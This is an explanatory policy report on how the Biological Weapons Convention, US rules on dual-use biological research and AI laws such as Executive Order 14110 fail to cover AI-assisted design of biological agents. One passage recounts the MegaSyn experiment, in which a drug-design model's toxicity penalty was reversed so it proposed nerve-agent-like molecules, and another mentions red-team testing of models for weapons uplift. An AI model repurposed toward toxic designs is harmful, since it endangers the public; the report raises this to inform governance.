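# Gaps in the governance of AI and biological weapons: the Biological Weapons Convention, rules on biological research, and AI law

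## How rules for biology and rules for AI came to be written separately

Three bodies of rules bear on the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) helps someone make a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring such weapons. National rules govern biological research and the dangerous pathogens that laboratories keep. Legislators only began drafting AI laws in earnest around 2021. Diplomats negotiated the treaty, health and agriculture departments wrote most of the laboratory rules, and officials who deal with markets and technology drafted the AI laws. Each group was addressing a different danger, and for decades none had much reason to look at the others' work.

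### Weapons, dual-use research and two kinds of AI model

A biological weapon spreads bacteria, viruses or other living agents, or toxins that organisms make, to harm people, animals or crops. States have turned very few of the thousands of disease-causing microorganisms into weapons, according to the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report. States that tried to make biological weapons often did so on a large scale. Every major combatant of the Second World War had some kind of programme. Japan attacked about eleven Chinese cities with plague, reportedly killing at least 700 people.

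Much of the underlying science is ordinary medicine. The Fink committee pointed out that some methods for weakening a live virus to make a vaccine also have offensive applications. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. The 2004 charter of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, contains a similar definition.

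In the best-known case of the time, researchers in Australia trying to make an infectious contraceptive for wild mice found that their engineered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and after the paper came out in February 2001 some critics complained that it gave terrorists a road map. The National Research Council committee sided with the journal, arguing that the techniques were already in print and that the paper alerted other scientists that such a virus could get round a vaccine.

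Two kinds of AI model matter here. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model GPT-4, learns from very broad data and can do many kinds of task, from explaining a scientific paper to troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. A biological model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. AlphaFold2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) points out that GPT-4 and AlphaFold2 both use the transformer architecture, and that the two kinds of model complement each other because a language model can help a less experienced researcher operate a biological one.

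### From idea to release

A biological attack has several broad stages: forming an intention and a plan, choosing or designing an agent, obtaining material, doing the laboratory work, and releasing the result. A language model can offer advice on any of these stages, while a biological AI model is mostly relevant to design.

Pannu and colleagues note that attackers would still need sophisticated equipment, time and tacit knowledge to turn a plan or design into a weapon. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, write in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* that someone has to synthesize and test an AI-generated DNA sequence before anyone knows whether it does what the model predicted.

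Most of the older rules therefore apply to the physical stages, where materials can be counted, locked up or withheld from sale. In the United States, anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of "select agents" must register. Before filling an order for custom DNA or RNA, a company that does synthesis screening checks the customer and looks in the order for any "sequence of concern", a stretch of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

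| Stage | Rules that attach to it | What triggers them |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and plan | The Convention, for states; criminal law, for individuals | Hostile purpose |
| Design on a computer | AI laws, through duties on the model's developer; few rules on biological research | Training compute, type of use, size of the company |
| Acquiring material | Select-agent registration; synthesis screening | A name on a list; a sequence of concern |
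| Laboratory work | Biosafety guidelines; dual-use research policies; select-agent rules | Public funding; a listed agent |
| Release | The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for use in war; criminal law | The act itself |

Few biological rules apply at the design stage. AI laws do cover it, but they place duties on the model's developer, and those duties often apply long before any particular user makes a request.

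### Biology: from state programmes to grant conditions

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States. His government had concluded that such weapons could threaten large populations as gravely as nuclear weapons and be much simpler and cheaper to make, and that the American programme was pioneering a technology that others could easily copy. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union then sponsored the Convention, which governments began signing in 1972.

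The Biological Weapons Convention was an agreement between states about their own arsenals. It allows research for peaceful or protective ends, so whether a programme is lawful depends largely on its purpose. The Fink committee wrote that the Convention addresses only the actions of states and that nobody had intended it to guard against individuals or groups, although Article IV obliges members to pass national laws that can do so. The US Congress took 17 years to pass one. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, ran a weapons programme despite it. More than 60,000 people worked in the programme by the early 1990s, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

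The first rules for laboratories arose from a different worry, mainly about accidents. In February 1975, a month before the Convention took effect, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of combining DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, issued guidelines the following year. These set out four levels of physical containment and assigned much of the review to local biosafety committees, each with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

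An institution that took any NIH support for recombinant DNA work had to apply the guidelines to all such work, including privately funded projects. Companies that took no NIH support could follow them voluntarily, and some did. Over the years, the NIH exempted nearly all recombinant DNA experiments except those involving human pathogens and certain animal and plant pathogens, because nobody had reported a case of disease from a recombinant organism.

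Terrorism led to a second set of rules, which covered materials and the people with access to them. In 1996, Congress passed controls on the transfer of dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that shipped select agents had to register and report each transfer, according to the National Academies, but the rules covered only shipping. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. The National Academies put the direct economic impact at more than $1 billion.

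Congress reacted within weeks by passing the PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify, and barred "restricted persons" from handling select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 extended registration to possession and use, required physical security, and had the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) vet people with access. The Fink committee thought these provisions were radically changing a field that had been basically open.

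The National Academies volume describes a regulatory system that covered workers' safety, the environment and, increasingly, access to materials. The committee found that, outside research on human subjects, no one had the job of judging whether a particular project was appropriate.

The committee proposed to fill that gap with light oversight. According to the National Research Council's summary, seven types of "experiments of concern", including making an infectious agent more lethal and making a vaccine ineffective, would need approval from existing biosafety committees at some 400 American institutions. A national advisory board would keep scientists and security officials talking. The committee preferred this approach to banning whole areas of research. It also endorsed a principle from a 1985 Reagan-era directive, according to the Arms Control Association's summary, *National Academy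 of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research*, that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should use classification where it needs control.

In 2011 the advisory board reviewed work by two NIH-funded teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin. The teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a stand-in for people. The board first asked the journals to withhold the methods, but in March 2012 it agreed that revised papers could be published. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), this dispute brought the phrase "gain of function" into public debate. The phrase refers to research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

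Policies on dual-use research followed in 2012 and 2014, and a framework for reviewing work on potential pandemic pathogens followed in 2017. The 2014 policy used a list of 15 agents and toxins. All of these policies were applied through the terms of federal funding, so they generally did not cover a laboratory without federal money. The select-agent law still applied to such a laboratory if it held a pathogen listed under that law.

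### AI: from products to computing power

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of a general AI law treated AI much as European law treats other products. It sorted systems by their intended use. The heaviest duties fell on AI in goods that already needed safety checks, such as machinery and medical devices, and on uses that could damage fundamental rights, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Biological weapons were not on the list of high-risk uses. Sorting by intended use was sensible for a program that ranks job applicants, which has one function and can go wrong in foreseeable ways.

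Rules based on intended use did not suit models with no particular intended use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, European negotiators worked out separate duties for general-purpose models. To identify the most capable ones, they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They set the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Joe Biden had chosen 10^26 FLOP in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023).

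Compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb for transformers is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the small units into which developers cut the training data). A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^12, or roughly 10^23 FLOP. The result is the same whether the tokens come from novels or from viral genomes. A compute threshold is a guess at general capability, so a regulator concerned with biology in particular has to add another criterion.

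### Why the two stayed apart

Much of the separation comes from the legal texts, which apply under such different conditions that a gap could open without anyone deciding to create one. The Convention applies to hostile purposes, the select-agent rules to listed agents, and the biosafety guidelines and dual-use policies to work with federal grants. AI rules apply based on training compute, the type of use and, in some later statutes, the developer's revenue. A company that uses its own money to train a model on protein sequences, holds no pathogens and has no hostile purpose therefore meets none of the conditions in the biological rules, and growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory does not trigger the AI rules.

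Reactive rulemaking made this separation worse. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American laws, policies and guidelines on biosafety and biosecurity were responses to specific events. Gene splicing, the anthrax letters and the H5N1 papers each led to rules about the concerns they had raised, and none of these events involved an AI model.

Different agencies also oversee the two fields. The US health and agriculture departments run the select-agent programme together, with the FBI checking people's backgrounds, while Biden gave the Department of Commerce the job of collecting reports on AI models. The Fink committee found in 2004 that few American biologists knew anything about the country's old weapons programme or the concerns of its security agencies, whereas physicists had worked with those agencies since at least the Second World War. This is good evidence of a distance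 between biologists and security officials. A similar distance between biologists and AI regulators, a profession that hardly existed in 2004, is a fairly safe inference.

The assumption that danger lies in materials and skilled people is harder to document, though the rules certainly seem to reflect it. The National Academies explained that laboratories with select agents deserve special security because some of them keep purified strains and their staff may know how to grow them. Registration, locks and background checks all follow from that assumption.

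Yet the experts who advised the government did not accept this belief without qualification. The Fink committee called it futile to imagine that anyone could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens the way governments restrict access to fissile material. In 2002, scientists had reported assembling poliovirus from chemically synthesized pieces of DNA. A congressman's resolution criticising the publication did not pass, and the committee judged that the laborious method gave a terrorist no technical advantage. Still, the work showed that scientists could in some cases make a virus from its genetic sequence, without a stored sample. Critics of the select-agent approach later objected that a list ["assumes that we already know what to worry about"](S5).

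 The Congressional Research Service reports that objection alongside a second one, that lists cannot keep pace with threats nobody has yet thought to add.

A simpler explanation is that the biological rules are old. Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that American biosecurity frameworks contained no guidance on the particular problems of AI, and that nearly all of them dated from before its recent rapid growth. This is plainly right for the rules of 1976, 2002 and 2012.

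The age of the rules can only partly explain why they were written separately. In May 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, the White House issued a new policy on dual-use research that again left out *in silico* work, meaning research done only on computers. It merely encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. The policy that replaced it in July 2026 still does not prohibit purely computational research unless an "entity of concern" is involved, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then, officials knew about AI and had written about it at length.

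### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was an early attempt to deal with AI and biology in one document. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

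Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to have the Commerce Department make companies report on such models. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's parameters and how they were protected, and pass on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government published its own testing guidance, these results had to include those of any tests the company had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This covered only tests that companies had run, so a company that had run none had no result to hand over. The reporting provisions also did not require a licence to train or release a model.

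The order's interim thresholds required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order gave no derivation for either number, and both were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

The threshold fit awkwardly with the rest of the order. It could cover models that the formal definition seemed to leave out, because protein sequences are hardly "broad data" and a model trained on them may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. But it reflected the possibility that a specialised model might matter at a size too small to attract attention in a chatbot.

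On the biological side, Biden ordered the White House science office to write a framework within 180 days for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had 180 days to require their grantees to buy these materials only from suppliers that followed it. One reason given in the order for these steps was that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. The science office published the framework in April 2024.

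So the order covered both AI and biology but kept the usual test for each. Whether a company had to report a model depended on the computing power used to train it, and whether a buyer had to use a supplier that screened its orders depended on federal funding. The funding requirement did not apply to customers who bought DNA with private money, even if an AI model had designed the sequence.

The order did commission work from the National Academies on AI and biosecurity, including the risks of training models on pathogen data that the government owns or pays for. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to write an assessment, which went to the White House in April 2024 and was made public that June. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the department thought AI could both strengthen and endanger American biosecurity. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of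 AI on CBRN Threats*, the department also pointed to the combination of AI with limitations in existing biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, now lists it as defunct. Presidents can revoke executive orders at will, and this revocation also ended the 10^23 threshold for biological models. The select-agent rules, which Congress had put into statute in 2002, stayed in force.

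## What the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits and whether that reaches AI

The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and a state may leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 189 States Parties. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. None of the treaty's 15 articles mentions computers, so whether it reaches AI depends on how broadly a few words from 1972 are interpreted, chiefly "develop", "equipment" and "assist".

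### The main articles

Under Article I, a state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production" if their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The state makes the same promise about weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

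Article III bars states from transferring the items listed in Article I to "any recipient whatsoever". Its ban on assistance is narrower, covering only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. This wording comes from the copy of the treaty in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*.

Article IV requires each state to take any measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.

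Under Articles V and VI, states promise to consult one another about problems, and a state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) records that no state had yet lodged such a complaint. The procedure became prominent later, when Russia alleged that Ukrainian laboratories were doing weapons research. Barry de Vries, a specialist in public international law, calls the allegations false in *Biological Weapons* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy.

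Article VII commits states to help any State Party that the Security Council finds to be in danger because of a violation of the treaty. But a private group could carry out an attack without any state breaking the treaty. In 2011 the conference noted that States Parties were willing, where appropriate, to help a country attacked with biological weapons "by anyone".

Article X, by contrast, gives states the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and obliges them to facilitate that exchange. *BWC Article X*, by Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, describes this as a duty to provide cooperation and assistance. Many countries in the Global South want richer states to do more under Article X, so any attempt to restrict biological software through the Convention would almost immediately meet objections based on it.

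### The general-purpose criterion

Article I restricts biological agents according to their purpose and quantity, a test called the general-purpose criterion, and does not list specific pathogens. For example, a hospital may lawfully keep botulinum toxin, which doctors use to relax muscles, but an amount larger than any hospital could use is unlawful.

How an agent was designed makes no difference to this test. If a government designed a virus with a biological AI model and then grew it as a weapon, it would break Article I just as it would with anthrax from the soil. There is hardly any disagreement on this point. Bijl, Cürük and Ding reach the same conclusion in *The INTENT Framework* about AI-designed pathogens and automated laboratories, since both still involve biological agents.

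Review Conferences have strengthened this reading. They cannot rewrite the treaty, but they can record by consensus what the States Parties take it to mean, and these records carry political weight. The *Final Document* of the Fourth Review Conference (1996) declared that the Convention covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered, as well as their components". The 2006 text added that this applies whether the agents affect humans, animals or plants. In 2011 the conference reaffirmed that Article I covers new work in the life sciences and in any other relevant "fields of science". The conference did not name computer science, but a program that designs proteins is fairly obviously relevant.

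Delegates had their next chance to be more specific at the Ninth Review Conference, which opened on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. BWPP (2022), a civil-society network that reports on the meetings, wrote at the time that delegates went through the treaty article by article, starting from the 2016 declaration. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that they did not reach consensus, so the last agreed reading of the articles is from 2016, before large language models existed in anything like their present form.

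Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological weapons policy, wrote in a compendium published by SIPRI (2025) that the criterion's coverage becomes uncertain where the harm does not involve a biological agent. Her example is a synthetic structure that is inspired by DNA or RNA but counts as neither, and that interferes directly with the nervous or immune system. She had no doubt that the treaty was intended to prohibit such a weapon, even if its wording was less clear. Using genetic data for surveillance or coercion probably falls outside the treaty.

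In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), James Giordano of the US National Defense University argues that the breadth of the criterion has turned disputes into arguments about interpretation. He writes that the language can condemn a malicious product without covering the earlier activities that made it possible. AI models are part of those earlier activities.

The Convention also has no court or standing body to decide such arguments. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Bijl and colleagues recount that States Parties then disagreed about whether insects could be biological weapons, and that Denmark and the Netherlands thought the Convention did not cover them. States may well have similar trouble agreeing on whether the Convention covers software.

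### Is designing an agent on a computer "developing" it?

Suppose that scientists in a government programme use a model to design a more dangerous virus, save the sequence and make nothing.

The argument that they have broken Article I starts with the article's ban on developing as well as producing. "Develop" must therefore cover something that happens before anyone has produced an agent, and weapons developers normally begin with a design. If the ban applied only once a laboratory had grown the virus, "develop" would add very little to "produce". The SIPRI compendium's chapter on chemical weapons makes a similar argument about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own general-purpose criterion. According to the chapter, developing and producing chemical weapons violates that treaty whether or not AI supports the process.

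The opposing argument is that Article I prohibits states from developing *agents* or *toxins* of certain types and in certain quantities, and a computer file is neither. A file cannot infect anyone and has no quantity that an inspector could weigh. In February 2024, 38 scientists and other experts from 32 countries met in Trieste for an unofficial simulation of a scientific advisory body for the Convention. Their report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), notes that AI tools produce digital outputs, not biological material, but does not address whether a digital output could itself breach Article I.

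Purpose is a further complication because defensive research is lawful, and a team that wants to know whether a vaccine would protect against a redesigned virus may need to work out what that virus would look like. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, call this a feedback loop, because the tools for defending against an AI-designed pathogen could also be used to create it.

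Design is probably best read as development when it is a step in a weapons programme. The programme as a whole is developing an agent, and it would be strange if its first months were lawful only because the work was done on a computer. Designing a sequence out of scientific curiosity, with no plan to make a weapon, is not a breach. The hard case is a state that builds up a library of dangerous designs for possible future use and never synthesises any of them. No Review Conference has dealt with this case. Other states would also have trouble detecting such a library, because the Convention has no verification system and the files would fit on a laptop.

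### Is an AI model "equipment"?

The purpose test that makes Article I so broad for agents also limits which tools it covers. Equipment falls under the article only if it was *designed* to use agents or toxins for hostile purposes, so a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT does not qualify. Neither does a protein-design model that a university trains for drug research, even if a malicious user could get something dangerous out of it.

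A model deliberately turned towards harm is a closer case. In the SIPRI compendium, Lentzos describes an experiment that a drug-development company ran for a Swiss conference in 2021. The company's software, MegaSyn, normally rewards molecules that act on a medical target and penalises those it predicts to be toxic. The team reversed the penalty so that the software searched for toxic molecules. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 virtual molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

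These were chemicals, and the team was trying to raise the alarm. If a government did the same with toxins from living organisms because it wanted weapons, the purpose would be hostile. But the words "designed to use" would still be a problem, because a design model only suggests what the agent should be, while a sprayer or a bomb uses it. Software that controlled a sprayer would be much easier to classify as equipment.

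De Vries reads the text more broadly. In the Lieber Institute article, he says the prohibition applies to "agents, equipment, and technology" without a peaceful justification, and he regards its language as technologically neutral. But the word "technology" does not appear in Article I.

Export controls offer a rough comparison. The Australia Group, an informal club of 42 countries and the European Union, keeps common lists of pathogens, chemicals and laboratory equipment whose export its members agree to control. According to the SIPRI compendium, these lists cover software only where they mention it, in the sections on manufacturing equipment and toxic-gas monitors, and they do not mention AI. So the experts who write such lists name software when they want to include it. This is weak evidence for the narrower reading of the 1972 treaty.

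Whether the Convention covers an AI model itself may have limited practical importance. A state that builds a model to design biological weapons is probably already developing agents, which Article I bans separately. The question matters most if a state builds such a model and never runs it, which seems unlikely.

### Could releasing open weights be "assistance"?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. If a downloaded model helped someone make a biological weapon, this would raise the question of whether releasing the model had broken Article III.

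The ban on transfers probably does not apply to AI models. It covers transfers to any recipient, but only of the items listed in Article I, and a file of model weights is not an agent or toxin and is most likely not equipment either. The ban on assistance seems more likely to apply because it covers help given "in any way", which is broad enough to include useful software. Read literally, though, it covers only help to states and international organisations, so it would not cover help to a terrorist group.

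States Parties tried to close that gap in 2011 by reaffirming that Article III is broad enough to cover "any recipient whatsoever", including recipients below the level of a state. UNODA's website summary likewise describes the article as a promise not to assist "anyone". But the States Parties did not specify whether they meant transfers, assistance or both, and UNODA's summary does not change the treaty. Still, a government would get little sympathy for arguing that it had helped only terrorists.

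It also matters who releases the model, because Article III binds states. When a private company puts weights online, its government has at most failed to stop it. If a state laboratory published the same weights, the state itself would be acting. The clearest breach would be a government giving a model to another country knowing that that country's scientists wanted it for weapons. Article III does not specify how much a state must know or intend before its help counts as assistance, so whether careless publication is a breach remains open to argument.

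Defenders of open release can also cite the 2011 conference. It told states to authorise transfers only when the intended use is lawful. That rule suits the sale of a fermenter to a named buyer, but nobody can check the intended use of a file that thousands of strangers download. The conference also reiterated that states should not use Article III to limit transfers of knowledge and technology for peaceful purposes, and most people who download a biological model presumably want it for peaceful purposes.

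The Trieste participants noted that open-source AI tools raise national and international legal questions, but did not answer them. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, has warned that such models are largely free of any enforceable commitment against harmful use. This seems true of Article III, which could cover deliberately giving a model to a weapons programme but would have to be stretched considerably to cover ordinary publication.

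### What Article IV requires of a state with AI companies

The Convention, like other treaties of its kind, creates duties between states, so a company, a student, a terrorist or a software developer working at home cannot break it. Each state has to turn those duties into domestic law before its courts can punish anyone, and Article IV obliges states to do this.

The 2011 conference said states should pass laws, including criminal laws, that apply to people and companies on their territory and, where their constitutions allow it, to their nationals abroad. They should also secure dangerous agents in laboratories and in transit. The conference noted the value of codes of conduct, training for people able to modify pathogens, and measures to prevent "anyone" from developing biological weapons, but it did not mention software.

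Article IV can nevertheless reasonably be read to require some control of AI developers. States must "prevent" as well as "prohibit", and a criminal law that punishes someone after an attack does little to prevent one. The conference accepted this when it asked for laboratory security, which restricts many people who have no interest in weapons. If a government had good evidence that a model made by one of its companies would help people produce a pathogen, doing nothing would be hard to reconcile with the word "prevent". On this view, a duty to test models or limit access to their most dangerous functions is the same kind of measure as laboratory security.

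However, Article IV requires states to prevent the making and keeping of weapons, and states have never understood this to include regulating every tool that could contribute, such as microscopes and textbooks. It also lets each state decide, through its own constitutional processes, which measures are "necessary", and nobody checks those decisions. The US Congress took a long time to pass a law carrying out the Convention, apparently without legal consequence.

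At a minimum, a state fairly clearly needs a law that lets it prosecute anyone who makes a biological weapon, with or without AI. Whether it must also regulate the developer of the AI model is unsettled. The answer may change as evidence about the models changes, because what is "necessary" depends on how much danger there is.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council filled part of the gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, as part of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution requires every UN member, including countries outside the Convention, to adopt and enforce domestic controls that stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from developing, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Israel, for example, had neither signed nor joined the Convention when it attended the 2022 conference as an observer, and Egypt had signed but not ratified it.

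The resolution therefore goes beyond Article IV by covering more states and focusing explicitly on private actors. A committee helps governments carry it out. Like the Convention, the resolution works through national law and places no direct duty on companies.

Resolution 1540's treatment of AI is undeveloped. The SIPRI compendium quotes Thomas Wuchte, formerly the US special coordinator for the resolution, who would like the committee to consider extending trade controls to new technologies and says it has been reluctant to discuss this. According to the compendium's chapter on chemical weapons, states were unlikely to reach consensus on any substantial change. Giordano adds that compliance is uneven, and that the resolution commits states to building legal and regulatory capacity but sets no rules for running laboratories. A government could certainly cite the resolution as a reason to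 regulate biological AI models, but the resolution contains little about models that would require it to do so.

### Whether to widen the definition

Borkar and colleagues, writing for a competition run by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, want the treaty's States Parties to affirm new definitions of "biological agent" and "biological weapon". The first would include agents that harm "inanimate entities", such as building materials. The second would include "digital systems, computer code" designed to enable the production or use of agents for hostile purposes, or to disrupt the supply of a critical biological product.

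Their examples vary in strength. Microbes can corrode steel pipes within one to nine months, and an engineered strain might work faster. Article I does not require a living victim, but the Review Conferences' references to humans, animals and plants lend some support to a narrower reading, so a clarification could be useful. Another example is a hacker who alters an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machines make the code for a toxin. The authors call this a novel "method of production", but Article I already covers toxins whatever their method of production. They also cite the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which they say stopped vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months and cost more than $1.3 billion. That attack involved no biological agent, and treating an attack on a factory's computers as biological warfare would extend the Convention far beyond disease.

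The phrase "computer code" would at least remove the doubt about a model built specifically to design weapons. But the proposed definition keeps "for hostile purposes", so it would not apply to a company's chatbot or to an open-weight biological model that academics release for research. These are the models whose legal position is most disputed.

Bijl and colleagues reply that the existing definition is broad enough and that the real problem is proving intent. They would have assessors grade laboratories and production sites on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Assessors would treat missing safeguards as a warning sign, without having to prove a hostile plan. This might work for a laboratory that hides its protocols, but it would need some adapting for a firm that owns only computers.

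Amending the text also carries risks. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect only for the states that accept it, once a majority has done so, which could leave two versions of the treaty in force. A proposal to add "computer code" could also lead states to argue that the Convention did not cover code before. Iran has proposed a similar addition, as BWPP noted during preparations for the 2016 conference. It wants Article I to include the word "use", which negotiators left out to avoid duplicating the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Review Conferences instead declared that any hostile use is effectively a violation of Article I. Iran's proposals do not seem to have weakened the ban on use, so the danger of merely suggesting an amendment is easy to exaggerate.

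An agreed understanding, which Borkar and colleagues would accept in place of an amendment, is the safer route. Giordano suggests an annex with a shared vocabulary for new technologies and agreed signs of suspicious activity, which governments would update on a regular schedule. Neither proposal would change Article I, but both would need broad agreement among governments that in 2022 could not agree on a common account of the existing articles.

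Lentzos argues that getting states to comply with what they have already promised is the most pressing problem, more so than the treaty's coverage or emerging technology. The next Review Conference, due in 2027, could still adopt a common interpretation of how the treaty applies to AI. According to CBW Events (2026), which publishes reports on the Convention's meetings, States Parties will set the conference's dates when they meet on 14–16 December 2026.

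## The Convention's missing institutions and the talks on adding them

An agreed interpretation of the Convention would still need someone to apply it, and the treaty set up no organisation to do so. It has no inspectors and no standing body of scientists to tell governments what a new AI model can do in biology. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often call the Convention weak because of gaps like these. He also points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit.

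States Parties have been negotiating since 2023 over whether to add some of the missing institutions. Their working group has one week of meetings left, in December 2026.

### A very small staff

The Convention's only permanent staff work in its Implementation Support Unit, a very small team within the United Nations in Geneva. The unit organises meetings, circulates drafts and runs a sponsorship programme, but it has no power to inspect laboratories. The programme brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August 2026 talks with money from five governments and the European Union. UNODA's page for those talks lists three officials as contacts. In December 2025, an intern edited the draft report live on screen while delegates proposed amendments to each other's amendments, as Guthrie recounts in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

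Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent organisation that sends inspectors to chemical plants and a scientific advisory board that follows new research. The board can call on temporary groups of experts to study a single topic.

Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have had to improvise ways to learn about AI. On 20 August 2026, before the morning's negotiations, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had 45 minutes to brief them on what current AI systems can and cannot do that is relevant to biological risk. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit, organised the event, and the panel also included a biosecurity specialist from Johns Hopkins University. Such briefings may well be good, but AI companies have a stake in how governments see their products, and the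 Convention has no scientists of its own to check what they say.

Instead of undergoing inspections, States Parties have agreed to exchange yearly reports on laboratories and programmes, known as confidence-building measures. Each government writes its own report, and no inspector checks it. States also disagree about what the reports should cover. Russia, for instance, has pressed for the working group to consider its proposal on military laboratories that countries run abroad.

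### Why biology is hard to inspect, and software harder

Biology offers inspectors few objects as easy to recognise and count as missiles. The vessels in which a company grows microbes for a vaccine could also be used to grow them for a weapon. Because microbes multiply, a weapons programme can get by with a small stock and modest premises until it needs more. Inspectors also have more places to look, because the number of laboratories with high or medium levels of containment is growing, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI study by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026).

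The general-purpose criterion makes compliance harder to verify, because whether an item is prohibited depends on its purpose and quantity. Guthrie observes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the prohibitions therefore cover materials and technologies far beyond anything that looks like a weapon. The criterion keeps the Convention up to date as science changes, but an inspector who finds a fermenter and a culture must still determine what they are for and whether the quantity is justified.

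AI software, unlike a fermenter, is not a physical object. The experts at the 2024 Trieste simulation noted that AI systems and their data can be hosted in the cloud, with no need for a physical location of their own. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, they also discussed what a biological weapon looks like. The weapon components of a bomb or a missile are fairly easy to identify. AI is an enabling tool, and combining it with research that already has several possible uses makes the researchers' intentions even harder for outsiders to judge.

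In principle, States Parties could agree to declare the AI models they use in pathogen research. But a scientist can copy or delete a design file in seconds, and the server that holds it may be in another country. A false declaration might leave no physical trace until somebody ordered DNA or began to grow something. Verification of an AI-assisted weapons programme would probably have to concentrate on those later physical steps, as it would for a programme that didn't use AI.

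### The protocol talks that ended in 2001

In the 1990s, States Parties began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding supplement to the treaty, to add verification. They negotiated in a forum called the Ad Hoc Group, which by February 2000 was in its eighteenth session and had a "rolling text", a draft that delegates amend as they go along (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 2000).

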